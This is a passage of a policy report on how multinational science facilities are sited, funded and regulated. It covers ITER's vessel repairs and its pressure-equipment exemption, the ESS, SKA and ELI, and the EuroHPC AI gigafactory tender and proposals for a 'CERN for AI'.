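An Italian consortium, SIMANN, scanned the edges of the sectors at Cadarache, added weld metal where they were too low and cut them back with portable milling machines. The Indian company INOX-CVA replaced the shields' pipes and ground off about a tonne of silver, then polished the bare steel so it would reflect heat instead. Assembly of the modules resumed in September 2024. According to ITER Organization's *A summer of substantial progress* (2026), the last shield repairs finished in July 2026 and the last edge repairs on 2 September.

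ITER also changed its approach to licensing and now wants approval in steps, so that what it learns in earlier stages can reduce uncertainty about later ones (Agence ITER France, *Plénière d'ouverture*, 2026). This is sensible for a machine that nobody has operated before, but a problem found late would be harder to fix because the vessel would already be radioactive.

The same presentation lists restored trust with ASNR among the project's achievements since 2023, and the regulator's recent findings partly support this claim. After an unannounced inspection in July 2026, ASNR (2026) called the work it had checked broadly satisfactory but asked for clearer records of faults and better checks on some welds. The hold point was still an issue in April 2026, when ASNR referred to answers that ITER had not yet sent. By September the project was preparing to weld the vessel.

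### The exemption of April 2026

The vessel's double walls will contain cooling water under pressure. In 2009 the ITER Organization itself proposed classing the vessel as nuclear pressure equipment. The rules for such equipment required inspectors to examine the full thickness of every pressure-bearing weld. Kim and colleagues describe this requirement as one of the main difficulties in making the first sector.

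In March 2025 ITER asked for an exemption that French law allows for casings in which pressure is not a significant factor in the design. Martinez (2025) argued in *Exclusion de la Chambre à Vide d'ITER* that the vessel qualifies because electromagnetic forces determine how thick its walls must be, and they would need to be just as thick without any water. If the plasma drifts up or down, electric currents can flow through the steel, and the magnetic field then pushes hard on the walls.

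How far these forces exceed the effect of water pressure depends on the cases compared. The first two ratios below come from ITER's application. According to ASNR's *Avis d'expertise n° 2025-00128 du 16 décembre 2025* (2025), ITER calculated the others after ASNR's experts questioned its method. Baking means heating the vessel between experiments to drive out impurities.

| Plasma event | Water pressure | Effect compared | Ratio of electromagnetic to pressure effect |
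|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and severe | 11 bar, during experiments | Deformation | 14.9 |
| Rare and severe | 18 bar, during baking | Deformation | 4.4 |
| More frequent, less severe | 18 bar | Deformation | 2.7 |
| More frequent, less severe | 18 bar | Stress in most of the vessel | 2.5 |
| More frequent, less severe | 18 bar | Stress at local weak points | 2.0 |

The experts also noted that the severe event pushes on the walls about as hard as a pressure of 13 bar, similar to the water pressure. They thought the pressure rules could apply if the rules were meant to stop the vessel bursting under all such loads. They did not recommend for or against the exemption.

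ASNR granted it on 14 April 2026, after a two-week public consultation. ASNR's *Décision nº 2026-DC-042 de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection* (2026) describes the pressure forces as small compared with the electromagnetic ones, though the ratio is only 2 to 2.5. ITER had also reduced the maximum baking pressure to 18 bar before applying, which improved its case. ASNR has asked for an analysis of how the gentler baking will affect the machine's performance and safety.

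Few people have claimed in print that the regulator gave way, and the experts' opinion comes closest to that claim. One reason to suspect it did is that ITER badly wanted the change. Barabaschi, the director-general, called the change very important for the project's timely progress and mentioned the permitted size of weld defects. Under the new arrangement, ITER proposes that limit itself. An approved outside body must still check manufacture, installation and repairs, but ITER decides what that body checks and how often.

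However, the vessel is still legally a safety component under ASNR's supervision. ITER has 12 months to list its safety requirements, which must be based on recognised engineering codes. Its limit on weld defects must guard against sudden fracture. Other countries are also moving away from rules written for fission reactors. Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026) notes that Britain regulates fusion machines like other non-nuclear uses of radioactive material. ASNR probably gave ITER the benefit of the doubt on the classification, but it kept the power to refuse.

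### Shared manufacture or a difficult first attempt

ITER's leaders thought the project's organisation had contributed to the defects. In the ITER Organization's *Annual Report 2022*, Barabaschi called for clearer accountability, fewer layers of management and a culture in which anyone could raise technical problems early. World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak* (2022) reports that the ITER Council urged the central team and the domestic agencies to build a "project-wide quality culture". Incentives may also have contributed. A domestic agency earns credit by completing its parts, and the central team needed those parts to keep to its schedule, so neither had much to gain from stopping production.

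However, all nine sectors had faulty edges to some degree, whether they came from Korea or Europe. ITER Organization's *Where are we at?* attributes this to the welding techniques, which were the same for every sector, so a single manufacturer would probably have had the same problem. Noh and colleagues conclude that factories should have machined the edges last, to correct the damage from welding. A project with one owner could have overlooked that too. Sharing the work explains even less of the trouble with the thermal shields, since they came from one member and the main fault was in the design.

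The faults in the third Korean sector are harder to explain by inexperience. This sector, which arrived in April 2022, needed about 400 kg of added metal, while ITER estimated about 24 kg for each of the first two. Kim and colleagues had expected better quality control to prevent similar faults in later sectors. The increase fits ASN's finding that the project was slow to pass on what it had learned, but it is not conclusive evidence, because Hyundai may have done much of the welding before anyone noticed the faults in May 2020.

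Dated measurements of all nine sectors would help settle the question. If the sectors welded after May 2020 were no better than the earlier ones, the fault lay largely in how the partners shared information. Records of who approved each deviation, and whether anyone proposed stopping work, would show whether national interests played a part. It would also help to compare how quickly ITER corrected faults in parts the central team bought and in parts members supplied. The best comparison would be a vessel of similar size and precision built by one country, but nobody has built one.

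### What the regulator contributed

The project, not ASN, discovered the faulty edges through measurements and the cracked pipes through leak tests. The outside inspectors in the Korean factory did not stop the first sector from leaving with faulty edges, perhaps because their job was to check its safety as pressure equipment, not whether it would fit the adjacent sectors.

Assembly might have stopped at the same time without the refusal. In February 2022 the second module was still months from completion, and ITER would have needed more time to install it and prepare for welding. ITER would quite likely have found the extent of the cracking before it joined the two sectors.

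But ASN forced ITER to reconsider the slab and the radiation maps, which the cracks would not have done. It also kept ITER from welding the vessel with unproven methods when the project was still looking for ways to avoid a long delay. If the project had made such a decision itself, an unhappy member could have taken it to the Council, but the Council had no power to overrule ASN. The French regulator refused approval even though France, as host and a major contributor, had a strong interest in keeping ITER on schedule.

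## New hosts and split sites, 2003 to 2026: a neutron source, a telescope and a laser network

ITER's members could not afford two reactors, so they had to agree on one site. Governments had more room to compromise on other projects. Between 2009 and 2012, they put a neutron source in Sweden, gave laser centres to three countries in central and eastern Europe, and divided a radio telescope between southern Africa and Australia.

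### How Lund won the neutron source

The European Spallation Source (ESS) will fire protons at a tungsten target to release neutrons for studying materials. European institutes began planning it in the early 1990s. The United States and Japan opened similar facilities in 2007 and 2009, largely following the European concept of 1996. Hallonsten (2015), in *Unpreparedness and risk in Big Science policy*, blames Europe's slowness on its lack of a standing procedure, which meant that governments had to work out the legal and funding arrangements afresh for each facility.

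In 2002 the ESS had five candidate sites: two in Germany, two in Britain and one in Lund, in southern Sweden. Leading neutron researchers feared that it would take money from an upgrade of the neutron institute in Grenoble, and the project stalled. Britain and Germany withdrew their bids, apparently because they preferred other projects. Lund kept campaigning with a staff of two or three, and Bilbao in Spain and Debrecen in Hungary entered later. Lund therefore won partly because the countries with the most experience had withdrawn.

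Allan Larsson, a former finance minister, advised the Swedish government in 2005 that the benefits of the ESS would be mainly economic. He wanted the research budget to cover only about 3% of the construction cost, with another 20–25% coming from industrial support and private companies. In 2007 the government offered to pay 30%, which it later raised to 35%, and decided to use the research budget. It gave no reason for either change. Hallonsten found little evidence that other Swedish research suffered, because research spending was growing quickly. But nobody had evaluated whether the ESS suited Swedish science better than MAX IV, a synchrotron that many of the country's scientists preferred.

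When research ministers met in Brussels on 28 May 2009, nine countries supported Lund and one supported a rival, according to Physics World's *Sweden wins race to host next-generation neutron source*. Denmark, which had joined the Swedish bid, got the data centre in Copenhagen. Spain launched ESS-Bilbao, a centre to supply components, but by 2013 the centre's managers and the Spanish and Basque governments disagreed over whether to invest in Sweden or in Bilbao, according to Physics Today's *Spain at crossroads concerning accelerator facility* (2013). Spain's planned share of the ESS later fell from 5% to 3%. Spain pays 90% of that in kind, according to an ESS Bilbao fact sheet.

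The ministers had chosen a site without a detailed design or any binding promise of money. The United States had made a similar mistake with the Super Collider and never found foreign partners. Sweden took five years to find its partners. Germany, the last large contributor to join, agreed in July 2014 to pay 11% of the cost. By then the estimated cost was about 50% higher than in 2007. In-kind contributions also slowed the talks, according to Science's *European Spallation Source ready to start construction*.

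### What the ESS costs and when it will open

Sweden and Denmark are paying 47.5% of the construction cost, almost entirely in cash. The other 11 members are covering 52.5%, about 70% of it in kind. In-kind contributions should therefore make up about 37% of the total, or €685 million (Weeks 2017, *In-Kind Contributions*). This is slightly above the 35% the project's managers told the OECD was just manageable, and less than half the proportion at ITER.

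| Date | Cost | Expected start |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | €1.48 billion | First neutrons around 2019 |
| 2014 | €1.84 billion | Operation in 2019 |
| 2017–18 | At least €150 million over budget | First users in 2023 |
| December 2021 | About €550 million extra | Full operation in late 2027 |
| 2026 | No new figure | First neutrons in early 2027, users in early 2028 |

Sharing the work explains little of the overrun reported in 2017. Science|Business' *Spiralling bill for huge EU research neutron project sees schedule slip* (2017) attributes it to the prices of concrete, steel, staff and earthquake insurance. ESS (2021) blamed the next delay on the pandemic and technical challenges. About €400 million of the extra €550 million was for operations in 2026 and 2027, so construction costs rose by much less than the full amount.

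In-kind supply appears to have caused some trouble. ESS's *Council confirms important step towards funding of the additional costs* reports that the ESS Council met in 2022 after a special session on the quality of components and how well they fitted together. Participants called for more expertise both at the ESS and among its partners. The official explanation of the delay may be incomplete, because an organization that depends on its members has reason to play down their mistakes.

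The latest setback came in late 2025, when a dip in the power supply damaged the moderator, the component that slows the neutrons to a useful speed. The German research centre at Jülich, which supplies the moderator in kind, was already due to make a replacement for later use, and ESS decided to install that one instead (ESS, *On the Road to Science*, 2026). In April 2026 ESS planned to send the first beam to the target on 27 January 2027, which depended on Jülich delivering the new moderator in October (ESS, 2026). A centrally managed project could also have lost a moderator this way.

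The facility will be less powerful at first than its supporters promised. The 2009 plan had a 5-megawatt beam and 22 instruments. The current plan has 15 instruments and an accelerator capable of 2 megawatts. By the end of construction, the managers hope to demonstrate about 0.5 megawatts and have six or seven instruments ready for users. The price of what members will get has therefore risen by more than the cost figures show.

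### The Swedish regulator's steps

The ESS is a European consortium, but it needs permits under Swedish radiation law. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority has licensed it one stage at a time.

| Application | Permit | What the permit allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2012 | July 2014 | Building at Lund, in principle |
| May 2016 | June 2017 | Installing the accelerator and target |
| July 2019 | October 2020 | Testing the first part of the accelerator |
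| October 2023 | 2024 | Testing the whole accelerator |
| December 2024 | February 2026 | Producing neutrons during tests |

In 2016 the ESS applied to install the whole facility. The regulator approved the accelerator and target but not the waste building or the neutron instruments, which the ESS had not described in enough detail, according to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Tillstånd* (2017). The approved work could not start until the regulator had reviewed reports on safety classification and digital controls. The ESS had also not shown that it could meet the requirements for radioactive waste and decommissioning, so it had to report on these every quarter.

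This approach let most of the construction continue while the ESS worked on the weak parts of its application. The risk is that a difficult problem stays unresolved until refusing permission would be very expensive. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Tillstånd för verksamhet med joniserande strålning* (2020) shows that the quarterly reports on waste were still compulsory more than three years later. But the regulator kept separate powers over testing and routine operation, so approving the installation did not commit it to approving the finished machine.

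Licensing does not seem to be holding up the project now. The ESS received its permit to produce neutrons on 11 February 2026 (ESS, 2026), almost a year before the first beam is due to reach the target. The permit is valid for five years, and the ESS will need another for routine operation.

### A telescope on two continents

The Square Kilometre Array (SKA) is a radio telescope that uses computers to combine signals from many antennas. Its frequency range is too wide for any single type of antenna to cover well. A dish focuses radio waves properly only if it is many wavelengths across. At the SKA's lowest frequencies the waves are up to 6 metres long, so large numbers of simple fixed antennas are cheaper than enormous dishes. The telescope therefore needed two separate arrays wherever it was built.

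The SKA Site Advisory Committee (2012) concluded that either southern Africa or Australia and New Zealand could host the telescope. It unanimously preferred southern Africa, which it judged stronger on technical and scientific factors and on cost and implementation. Antenna layout and the supply and price of electricity were decisive, according to IOL's *Beam me up SKA*.

The members put off a decision in April 2012 and asked a working group whether the telescope could use both sites. On 25 May a majority of the five members that were not bidding (Canada, China, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain) voted to split the telescope between the sites, Physics World reported. South Africa's science minister, Naledi Pandor, said in a statement that the members had split it "in order to be inclusive". *Dual SKA site 'maximises value'* (Rasool, 2012) reports that she also denied the split was a political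 compromise.

A practical argument for using both sites was that each country had already invested in a smaller telescope that could become part of the SKA. But if existing investment earns a country part of a project, rival bidders have an incentive to start building before anyone has chosen a site.

The working group estimated that a second site would add €17–29 million to the cost of the first phase, according to The Conversation's *Science vs politics in the SKA decision*. This was less than the uncertainty in that phase's cost, about 8%, and savings elsewhere might offset it. The group did not estimate the effect on the full telescope. IOL's *SKA* reports that the group acknowledged two sites would cost more to build and run and would add risk. The group's task was to find a workable way to use both sites, so its low figure did not come from a neutral comparison.

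The 2012 plan put dishes in Africa and low-frequency antennas in Australia, but it also included more dishes in Australia, building on the telescope already there. In 2015 the members shelved the additional Australian dishes to keep the first phase within budget. Putting the same technology in both countries was thus among the first parts of the compromise they gave up.

Construction began in both countries in December 2022, under a single organization headquartered in Britain. The Australian array produced its first image in March 2025, using 1,024 of its planned 131,072 antennas. Both arrays are still under construction in 2026.

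### Three laser centres and a broken contract

The Extreme Light Infrastructure (ELI) started as a plan for a single European laser facility. In 2009 its partners chose Czechia, Hungary and Romania to host one centre each. The Czech centre uses lasers to produce beams of particles and X-rays, the Hungarian one specialises in extremely short pulses, and the Romanian one studies atomic nuclei.

Funding was a major reason for this choice. The EU's regional development funds, which are mainly for poorer regions, covered most of the roughly €850 million cost. A single site in a rich country could not have drawn on them in the same way. The Czech centre stands just outside Prague because the city itself was too prosperous to qualify. But each government had its own grant and ran its own construction, and the association that coordinated the centres had no control over their contracts.

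This became a problem in Romania. The centre there had ordered a gamma-ray source from a consortium led by Italy's national institute for nuclear physics. The source would produce gamma rays by scattering laser light off fast electrons. The consortium said the building was unsuitable for its equipment. The Romanian institute in charge of the centre disagreed and cancelled the contract in 2018. The following year it ordered a different source from an American company.

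The dispute came while the three host countries were trying to set up a joint organization to run ELI, which they wanted Italy, among others, to join. Czechia and Hungary went ahead without Romania and founded the organization in 2021 with Italy and Lithuania. The contract dispute very likely contributed to Romania's absence. An organization with authority over all three sites could have checked the building against the equipment's requirements before either was finished, or at least appointed someone to settle the dispute.

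The technical damage was limited. Romania's main laser reached its planned power of 10 petawatts in 2019, and the other centres did not need the gamma source. Splitting ELI into separate centres therefore protected the science, although it also made the partnership harder to govern.

### When splitting a facility works

Splitting a facility is technically sound if each site can do useful work without constantly depending on the others. The SKA's arrays and ELI's lasers meet this condition. The ESS accelerator and target do not, because the proton beam has to run straight from one into the other, but the ESS data centre could easily go to Copenhagen. Joint supercomputers on separate sites also meet the condition if each job runs on one machine.

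The cost of splitting a facility depends mainly on what the second site duplicates. Suppose a facility needs two different instruments, which cost 400 each, and every site needs roads, power and support staff, which cost 100. Putting both instruments at one site costs 900, and putting one at each of two sites costs 1,000, or 11% more. Building both instruments at both sites costs 1,800. That may still be worthwhile if the project needs a backup, as Galileo did for its control centres, or if demand would keep both sites busy, but otherwise the members are paying for a second facility to avoid choosing between two countries.

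ELI falls somewhere in between. Its three centres do different work, but they all need experts in high-power lasers, whom they could have shared on a single campus. The regional funds may have made the extra cost of separate sites worthwhile for the project, since the alternative was probably a smaller facility or a long search for money.

Separate sites also need a common authority from the start of construction. One organization is responsible for both SKA arrays, so it can compare their needs and cut the less useful part when money runs short. ELI's partners did not set up a common authority until the centres were largely built. By then, a host that disagreed with the others could carry on alone.

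## Shared computers in Europe, 2018 to 2026: from EuroHPC to the AI gigafactories

Since 2018 the European Union and a group of participating states have jointly bought supercomputers for sites in several countries through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). All the computing time on these machines belongs to the governments that paid for them. In 2026 EuroHPC began looking for companies to build the AI gigafactories, which will be much larger. Governments will be customers of the gigafactories, with a fairly small share of the computing time.

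### How EuroHPC buys a supercomputer

EuroHPC invites national computing centres to apply to house a machine. A centre may apply for its own country or for a group of countries, and its backers must promise to pay what the Union does not. The Union and the participating states sit on EuroHPC's governing board, which chooses the host centres with advice from independent experts. EuroHPC then buys the computer through an open tender. The Union pays up to half the cost of buying and running the largest machines, and EuroHPC owns them for their first few years. For smaller machines, the Union pays up to 35% of the purchase price.

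The Union's share of the computing time matches its share of the cost, and the countries that paid the rest divide the remaining time.

LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, cost about €200 million. The European Union paid about half, Finland about a quarter, and some ten partner countries the rest. Time on the machine is divided in the same proportions. EuroHPC awards the Union's half to researchers and firms across the participating states, Finland has about a quarter, and the partners share the rest according to what they paid. A partner that put in €10 million would have about 5% of the total time. The Union and Germany each paid half the cost of JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, so Germany has half the time.

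Each partner's return coefficient in computing time is therefore 1 by design. Orders do not have to go to factories in the partner countries, and an American company, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, built LUMI. Only the site cannot be divided among the partners, and EuroHPC eased that problem by buying many machines. Its first round, in 2019, placed eight machines in eight countries.

### Nineteen AI factories

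An AI factory is a EuroHPC site that combines a computer suited to AI with training and technical help, mainly for start-ups, small firms and researchers. EuroHPC chose the first seven sites at the end of 2024. It then added six more, in France, Germany, Austria, Bulgaria, Poland and Slovenia, according to ActuIA's *EuroHPC selects six new sites including one in France*. The network now has 19 sites, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*.

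Europe spread out its sites but still built one very large computer, JUPITER. It ranked fifth in the November 2026 TOP500, a world ranking of supercomputers, and a second European machine of its class, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027 (EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026)). The ranking overstates Europe's position, though, because most companies do not enter their AI computers.

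The ranking also cannot show whether more sites brought in more users. A researcher in Lisbon can use LUMI over the network, so distance is a poor reason to build a computer in every country. Local staff may be a better reason, because a small firm might ask for help from a centre in its own city but never apply to one abroad. To test this, EuroHPC would have to compare how many users each site attracts from countries with and without a machine, and how long those users wait for computing time.

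### From three sites to seven

The European Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025, when it planned three to five sites with 100,000 AI chips each. An informal call for interest closed that June with 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states, according to BeBeez's *European Commission receives 76 expressions of interest for AI gigafactories initiative* (2025), though ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* gives 77. Vienna, Prague and the small Spanish town of Móra la Nova were among the places that wanted one (BeBeez). The proposals did not commit anyone to pay, so serious demand was probably lower.

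In January 2026 EU governments adopted Regulation 2026/150, which added gigafactories to EuroHPC's tasks. When EuroHPC opened the competition on 30 July, the number of sites had risen to as many as seven. EuroHPC expected them to be in at least seven member states, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026). The call therefore implied about one site per country before any bids had been compared.

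The competition has two lots, one for medium-sized sites and one for large ones. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) sets the minimum sizes and the Union's contribution to each project.

| | Medium-sized | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 4 | 3 |
| First phase, H100-equivalent chips | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Second phase, H100-equivalent chips | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Power for computing in the second phase | 120 MW | 150 MW |
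| Union money, first phase | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| Union money, second phase | up to €400 million more | up to €800 million more |

The tender measures chips in equivalents of the H100, a processor that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, and each newer chip counts as more than one. One chip in Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system counts as 7.26 H100s, so a large site could reach its full minimum of 100,000 with about 13,800 of them. The 2025 plan did not specify a type of chip. If the Commission meant 100,000 of the newest chips, the target is now much lower.

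In the first phase, four of the seven gigafactories could be only slightly larger than JUPITER, an existing European computer that EuroHPC rates at about 24,000 H100-equivalents. They would grow to three times JUPITER's size in the second phase, but EU funding for this expansion depends on the EU's 2028 to 2034 budget, which EU governments and the European Parliament have not yet agreed.

The Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU is offering €10 billion, which appears to combine up to €5 billion from the Union with the same amount from national governments. Only €1 billion of the Union's part is firm, so the commitment for the first phase is about €2 billion, including matching national money.

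### A promise to buy

The regulation allowed governments either to help pay for the computers or to promise to buy time on them. The tender uses the second method, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains. A consortium of companies raises the money and builds the site, and the Union and the participating states then buy computing time there for five years. The Union's purchases cannot exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment, and participating states must at least match them.

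Suppose a consortium spends €1 billion on equipment for the first phase of a large site. The cap is then €170 million, which is below the €200 million ceiling for such a site, so the Union buys €170 million of computing time. If the states match this, public purchases come to €340 million, or €68 million a year. The consortium would have to spend about €1.18 billion to receive the full €200 million from the Union. In either case, it also pays for the building, the electricity and the staff.

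The Union could eventually pay up to €1 billion per large site, but the cap makes that sum hard to reach because it would require almost €5.9 billion of computing equipment. EuroHPC estimates that a whole gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion. At €5 billion, the Union could pay no more than €850 million, even if the entire budget went on computing equipment.

This arrangement protects governments from some of the problems of older shared projects. A gigafactory's owners pay for their own overruns, which ELDO's members had to cover for one another. Public payments start only after the site passes a technical audit, so a consortium that finishes a year late waits an extra year for its money. The price of computing time for the second phase follows a formula based on the original bid, which limits what an operator can charge once governments depend on it.

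But governments get a much smaller share of the machine than they do at LUMI. At €2 an hour for one H100-equivalent, €400 million of public money buys 200 million hours. A large site with 40,000 H100-equivalents would provide about 1.75 billion hours in five years, so the public share would be about 11%. At €1 an hour, it would be 23%. Public users who want to train a very large model may need most of the chips at once, but the operator only has to provide them "on a best-efforts basis".

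The operator must find other customers for the rest. The tender lets large cloud companies from outside Europe rent capacity and run their own services on it, and it exempts those services from many of the rules meant to keep the sites under European control. Open Future objects that the customers big enough to make a gigafactory profitable probably include the companies whose dominance the scheme is supposed to reduce. This is a serious weakness, though perhaps hard to avoid in a scheme that relies mainly on private money. Bidders must show how they will bring in more European customers over time.

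### How national pledges steer location

The tender sets no country quotas, but EuroHPC can select a site only if the host state has firmly promised money for the first phase. A government may limit its promise to the best bid on its territory, and EuroHPC then cannot select any other bid there, however well it scores.

Suppose that four bids compete for the three large sites, and that Germany has promised enough money for only one.

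| Bid | Score | National money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bid A | 88 | Yes | Selected |
| German bid B | 85 | None left | Not selected |
| Italian bid | 80 | Yes | Selected |
| Greek bid | 70 | Yes | Selected |

The second German bid loses to one that scored 15 points lower. The rule therefore tends to spread sites among countries without negotiation. It also resembles the premium that hosts pay elsewhere, since a host must put up money before it can win. But the host gets computing time in return, so less of its payment is a true premium than at ITER or the European XFEL.

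Five countries pledged money for the large sites: Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain (Agence Europe). Unless others joined later, these pledges limited the three largest sites to those five countries before any expert read a bid. Portugal offered up to €200 million for a site at Sines, on its Atlantic coast, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). A host needs €200 million to match the Union's first-phase contribution to one large site.

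Countries can also bid together, with one site each, as long as one of the sites reaches full size. If the others are smaller, the Union divides its money in proportion to the number of comparable chips at each site. In the tender's example, a site with 40,000 chips gets €160 million and a partner site with 10,000 gets €40 million. Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reports that Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton have formed an alliance to make a joint bid of this kind. None of the Nordic or Baltic countries was among the five backing large sites, so the bid is presumably for a medium-sized one.

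Joint bids get little credit in the scoring. The credit falls under a heading worth 40 of the 100 points for impact. Impact makes up a fifth of the quality score, which is half of the final score, so the whole heading is worth at most 4 points out of 100. A shortfall in price or scale could easily outweigh that. The requirement for a national pledge matters far more, because no score can make up for a missing pledge.

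Governments may also influence the result through EuroHPC's governing board, on which the participating states sit. Under the tender, independent experts assess the bids and EuroHPC's executive director may suggest departures from their ranking, but the board makes the final choice. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* says that member states will have no role in evaluating and selecting the bids, which seems truer of the scoring than of the final choice.

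Losing bids that meet the minimum standard go on a reserve list for 12 months, which the board can extend by another 12. If more Union money becomes available, EuroHPC will generally offer it to the highest-scoring bids on the list. The list gives losing bidders some hope and costs far less than the compensation Japan received for losing the ITER site.

### The deadlines of late 2026

Bids were originally due on 12 November. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived and that the deadline had moved to 3 December. This was weak evidence that companies weren't interested, because a company preparing an application of up to 300 pages has little reason to submit it three weeks early.

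On 5 November EuroHPC postponed the deadline for medium-sized sites again, to 4 February 2027, but kept 3 December for the large ones. It did so to let member states finish their budgets and submit their financial commitments, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The new deadline for medium-sized sites was 12 weeks after the original one.

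Bidding for the large sites has closed. EuroHPC treats bids as confidential and will release nothing about the award until it has told the bidders the result. It planned to choose the winners in early 2027, who then have up to 18 months to start operating. The large sites could therefore open in the second half of 2028, and the medium-sized ones probably somewhat later.

Twelve weeks is short compared with the years governments spent arguing over JET or ITER, but computers lose value faster than reactors. By EuroHPC's index, Nvidia's best chips became about seven times as powerful from the H100 in 2022 to the Vera Rubin generation in 2026. A target that EuroHPC set in 2026 and measured in H100s will be less impressive by the time the sites open.

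### Compared with the largest commercial sites

SpaceX has proposed a data centre campus in Cochise County, Arizona, that could draw up to 6 gigawatts, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). At their full minimum size, the seven gigafactories together would need 930 megawatts for computing, less than a sixth as much. The comparison is rough, because the Arizona figure is a maximum and may include cooling and other equipment. The county had not approved the project when the report appeared in late November.

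Elon Musk's first Colossus computer, in Memphis, started up in 2024 with about 100,000 H100 chips. A large gigafactory doesn't have to reach that size until its second phase, at least four years later.

Consortia may build more, but the scheme gives them limited incentive to do so. A bid for a large site earns extra points for scale only up to 200,000 H100-equivalents, and the Union caps its payment regardless of the site's size.

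Spreading the chips across several sites accounts for part of the gap. The seven minimums add up to 600,000 H100-equivalents, which would be far more powerful for training a single large model if they were all on one site. The chips in a training run exchange data constantly, so seven distant sites cannot easily act as one. Separate sites work nearly as well for the many smaller jobs that firms and researchers run, or for answering users' questions with a finished model.

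A single site might not have attracted the same money, though. One government would have had to match as much as €5 billion from the Union, or several would have had to pay for computers in another country. LUMI's partners accepted the second arrangement, but the shared cost was only about €100 million, and they received computing time in exact proportion to what they paid. Perhaps governments would accept similar terms for a project 50 times as expensive, but EuroHPC has not asked them to.

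### Conditions on users and models

The tender sets many conditions on who controls the sites and who can see the data. Each consortium must have a lead organisation controlled from within the EU and a site in a member state. Operators must store core operating data in the EU, meet European cybersecurity rules and comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

They must also screen everyone who wants to use any of the site's computing capacity, including capacity that a foreign cloud company rents and resells. A public governance body will monitor what kinds of users the site has. If an agreement with an organisation from outside the EU could threaten the Union's security or strategic interests, it needs the body's approval in advance.

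Bidders can earn points for offering guardrails (filters that block harmful requests or answers), tools for checking safety compliance, and ways to audit models. These share 25 points with ready-made models and other services, and those 25 points contribute at most 6.25 of the 100 points in the final score.

The most important condition on the models themselves is probably compliance with the AI Act. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test it for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, 100,000 H100s would pass the threshold in about three days, and the 25,000 in the first phase of a medium-sized site would take less than two weeks. Any very large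 model trained at a gigafactory would therefore probably fall under these rules.

Those duties, however, fall on the model's developer, not the computer's owner. The governance body's power to approve foreign users is closer to a hold point, because it applies before the work begins. But the power depends on who the customer is and whether the agreement threatens European interests, so a European company training a dangerous model would not need approval.

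## Proposals for a multinational AI laboratory and pooled compute, 2017 to 2026

A "CERN for AI" would do its own research and, in most versions, train its own models, whereas the gigafactories will mostly rent out computing time. Its members would have to choose a site and agree on what to build, who may use it and who could stop the work if it became dangerous.

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, has argued for a multinational AI laboratory since 2017. He welcomed growing support for the idea in a later essay, *A CERN for AI and the global governance*. People now use the label "CERN for AI" for very different plans. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, proposed an "Island", a highly secure facility where a joint laboratory would study superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later supported a similar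 model, according to Lawfare. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage favors one civilian project that pools countries and companies, possibly with machines in several places. The International Centre for Future Generations, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, criticizes earlier proposals for focusing too narrowly on AI in science and universities.

### The European plans

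*CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the same Brussels think tank, called for a public laboratory that would look for more trustworthy kinds of AI. The laboratory would run three to ten research programmes on approaches that private companies neglect. The report estimated that the laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each containing two AI chips, to compete with those companies by 2026. It estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, with a central estimate of €31.5 billion.

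| Item | Cost over three years, € billion |
|---|---|
| GB200 units | 13 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 6.5 |
| Connections between the chips | 5 |
| Staff | 4.5 |
| Electricity | 1.5 |
| Other operating costs | 1 |

These figures suggest that juste retour would give governments little reason to join. Suppose a member pays a tenth of the total, or €3.15 billion, and foreign companies supply all the chips and connections. Even if the members divide the remaining spending, including salaries, in exact proportion to their contributions, that member's firms and residents earn only €1.35 billion, or 43 cents for each euro it pays. At ESA the figure is about 85 cents. Unless governments valued the computing time and the models themselves, they would be paying for a foreign company's chips and getting little in return at home.

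Juijn and colleagues would allow the machines to be placed on at most five campuses, linked by fast connections. They expected governments to want machines in every participating country, but argued against this because distant sites are poorly suited to training one large model. With five campuses, each would have 40,000 units, which they considered enough to train models as large as those the leading companies were then developing. Researchers would work together at one separate hub, in a city with good transport and an existing AI community.

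A follow-up report, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), recommends setting up the institution as a joint undertaking, the legal form that EuroHPC uses, on the grounds that a treaty would take too long. EuroHPC started work ten months after the Commission proposed it. CERN's history is a little more encouraging for a treaty, since its founders went from the first meeting of the provisional council to a finished convention in about 14 months, but fewer governments were involved and the project was much cheaper.

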